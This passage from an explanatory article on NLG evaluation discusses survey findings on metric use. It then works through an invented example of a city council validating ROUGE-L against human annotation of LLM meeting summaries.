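The most recent survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), covers more papers but does not give the share that used ROUGE or BERTScore alone. It used LLMs to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025, with a sample checked by hand. About 95% of papers used automatic metrics throughout the period. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Papers kept using word-matching scores alongside the newer methods. Sole reliance on ROUGE has therefore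 probably become less common, but papers have mostly added another automatic method, and only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their LLM judges against human judgments.

### Validating a score on one dataset

A team can test whether a score is valid for its own documents by annotating a sample. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, is a good model because it tests validity and robustness separately. To test validity, annotators made by hand the yes-or-no decisions behind each automatic metric for 160 outputs of one LLM. They agreed on 91.7% of 2,688 judgments and resolved the rest, and the researchers correlated the results with the automatic scores. To test robustness, the researchers changed the metrics' components and thresholds and checked whether the scores stayed stable.

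This example applies the same idea to ROUGE-L, with invented numbers. A city council has an LLM summarise committee meetings and uses the clerks' summaries as references. It wants to know whether it can use ROUGE-L to find summaries that need checking, tell which of two models is more accurate, or detect a faulty update.

The council draws 200 summaries at random, all by one model, so that differences between models can't create a correlation. Two annotators who don't know the scores compare every sentence with the transcript. They record misreadings, additions and omissions separately. At $30 a summary, this costs about $6,000 per annotator. The annotators find errors in 40 of the summaries.

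Pairing each of the 40 faulty summaries with each of the 160 sound ones gives 6,400 pairs. If the faulty summary has the lower ROUGE-L in 3,968 of them, the rate is 62%. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 72% for this rate, so ROUGE-L probably carries some information about errors.

The council then repeats the comparison with word count in place of ROUGE-L. Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries tend to be less faithful, so length alone may separate the two groups. If it works as well as ROUGE-L, the council can use word count and doesn't need to collect references.

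If annotators mark 12 summaries as misreadings, and these have lower ROUGE-L scores than the sound summaries in 55% of pairs, the interval around that figure runs from about 38% to 72%. It includes 50%, the rate expected by chance, so we can't tell from this sample whether ROUGE-L detects misreadings at all. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about three times as many summaries.

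The council can now decide about each use.

A clerk who intends to read every summary might start with those that score lowest on ROUGE or BERTScore, but the council shouldn't publish the rest unread. At a detection rate of 62%, and with the same bell-curve assumptions used to calculate that rate from a correlation, the lowest-scoring 50 of the 200 summaries would contain about 15 of the 40 faulty ones. The other 150 would contain about 25, an error rate of 17%, compared with 20% for the whole sample.

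**Choosing the more accurate model.** One dataset and two models produce a single comparison, which ROUGE-L could get right by chance. Annotating 200 of the second model's summaries allows a direct comparison of error rates. If 12% of them contain an error, the difference between the models is eight percentage points, with an interval from about one to 15 points, and the council doesn't need the ROUGE-L score to choose.

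To use ROUGE or BERTScore as a warning of a faulty update, the council needs to know how much the average score moves when nothing has changed. It runs the current model twice on the same 500 meetings. If scores for the same meeting have a standard deviation of 0.035 between runs, the difference between the two averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a drop of more than 0.004 is unlikely to be noise. Such a drop is a reason to read a few dozen summaries. The absence of a drop gives no information about misreadings, so the council should also have people check a small random sample after every update.

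These results apply to one model and one kind of meeting. A better model will make fewer errors. If 2% of its summaries are faulty, a sample of 200 would include only about four faulty ones, too few to estimate a rate. Finding 40 would take about 2,000 annotations.
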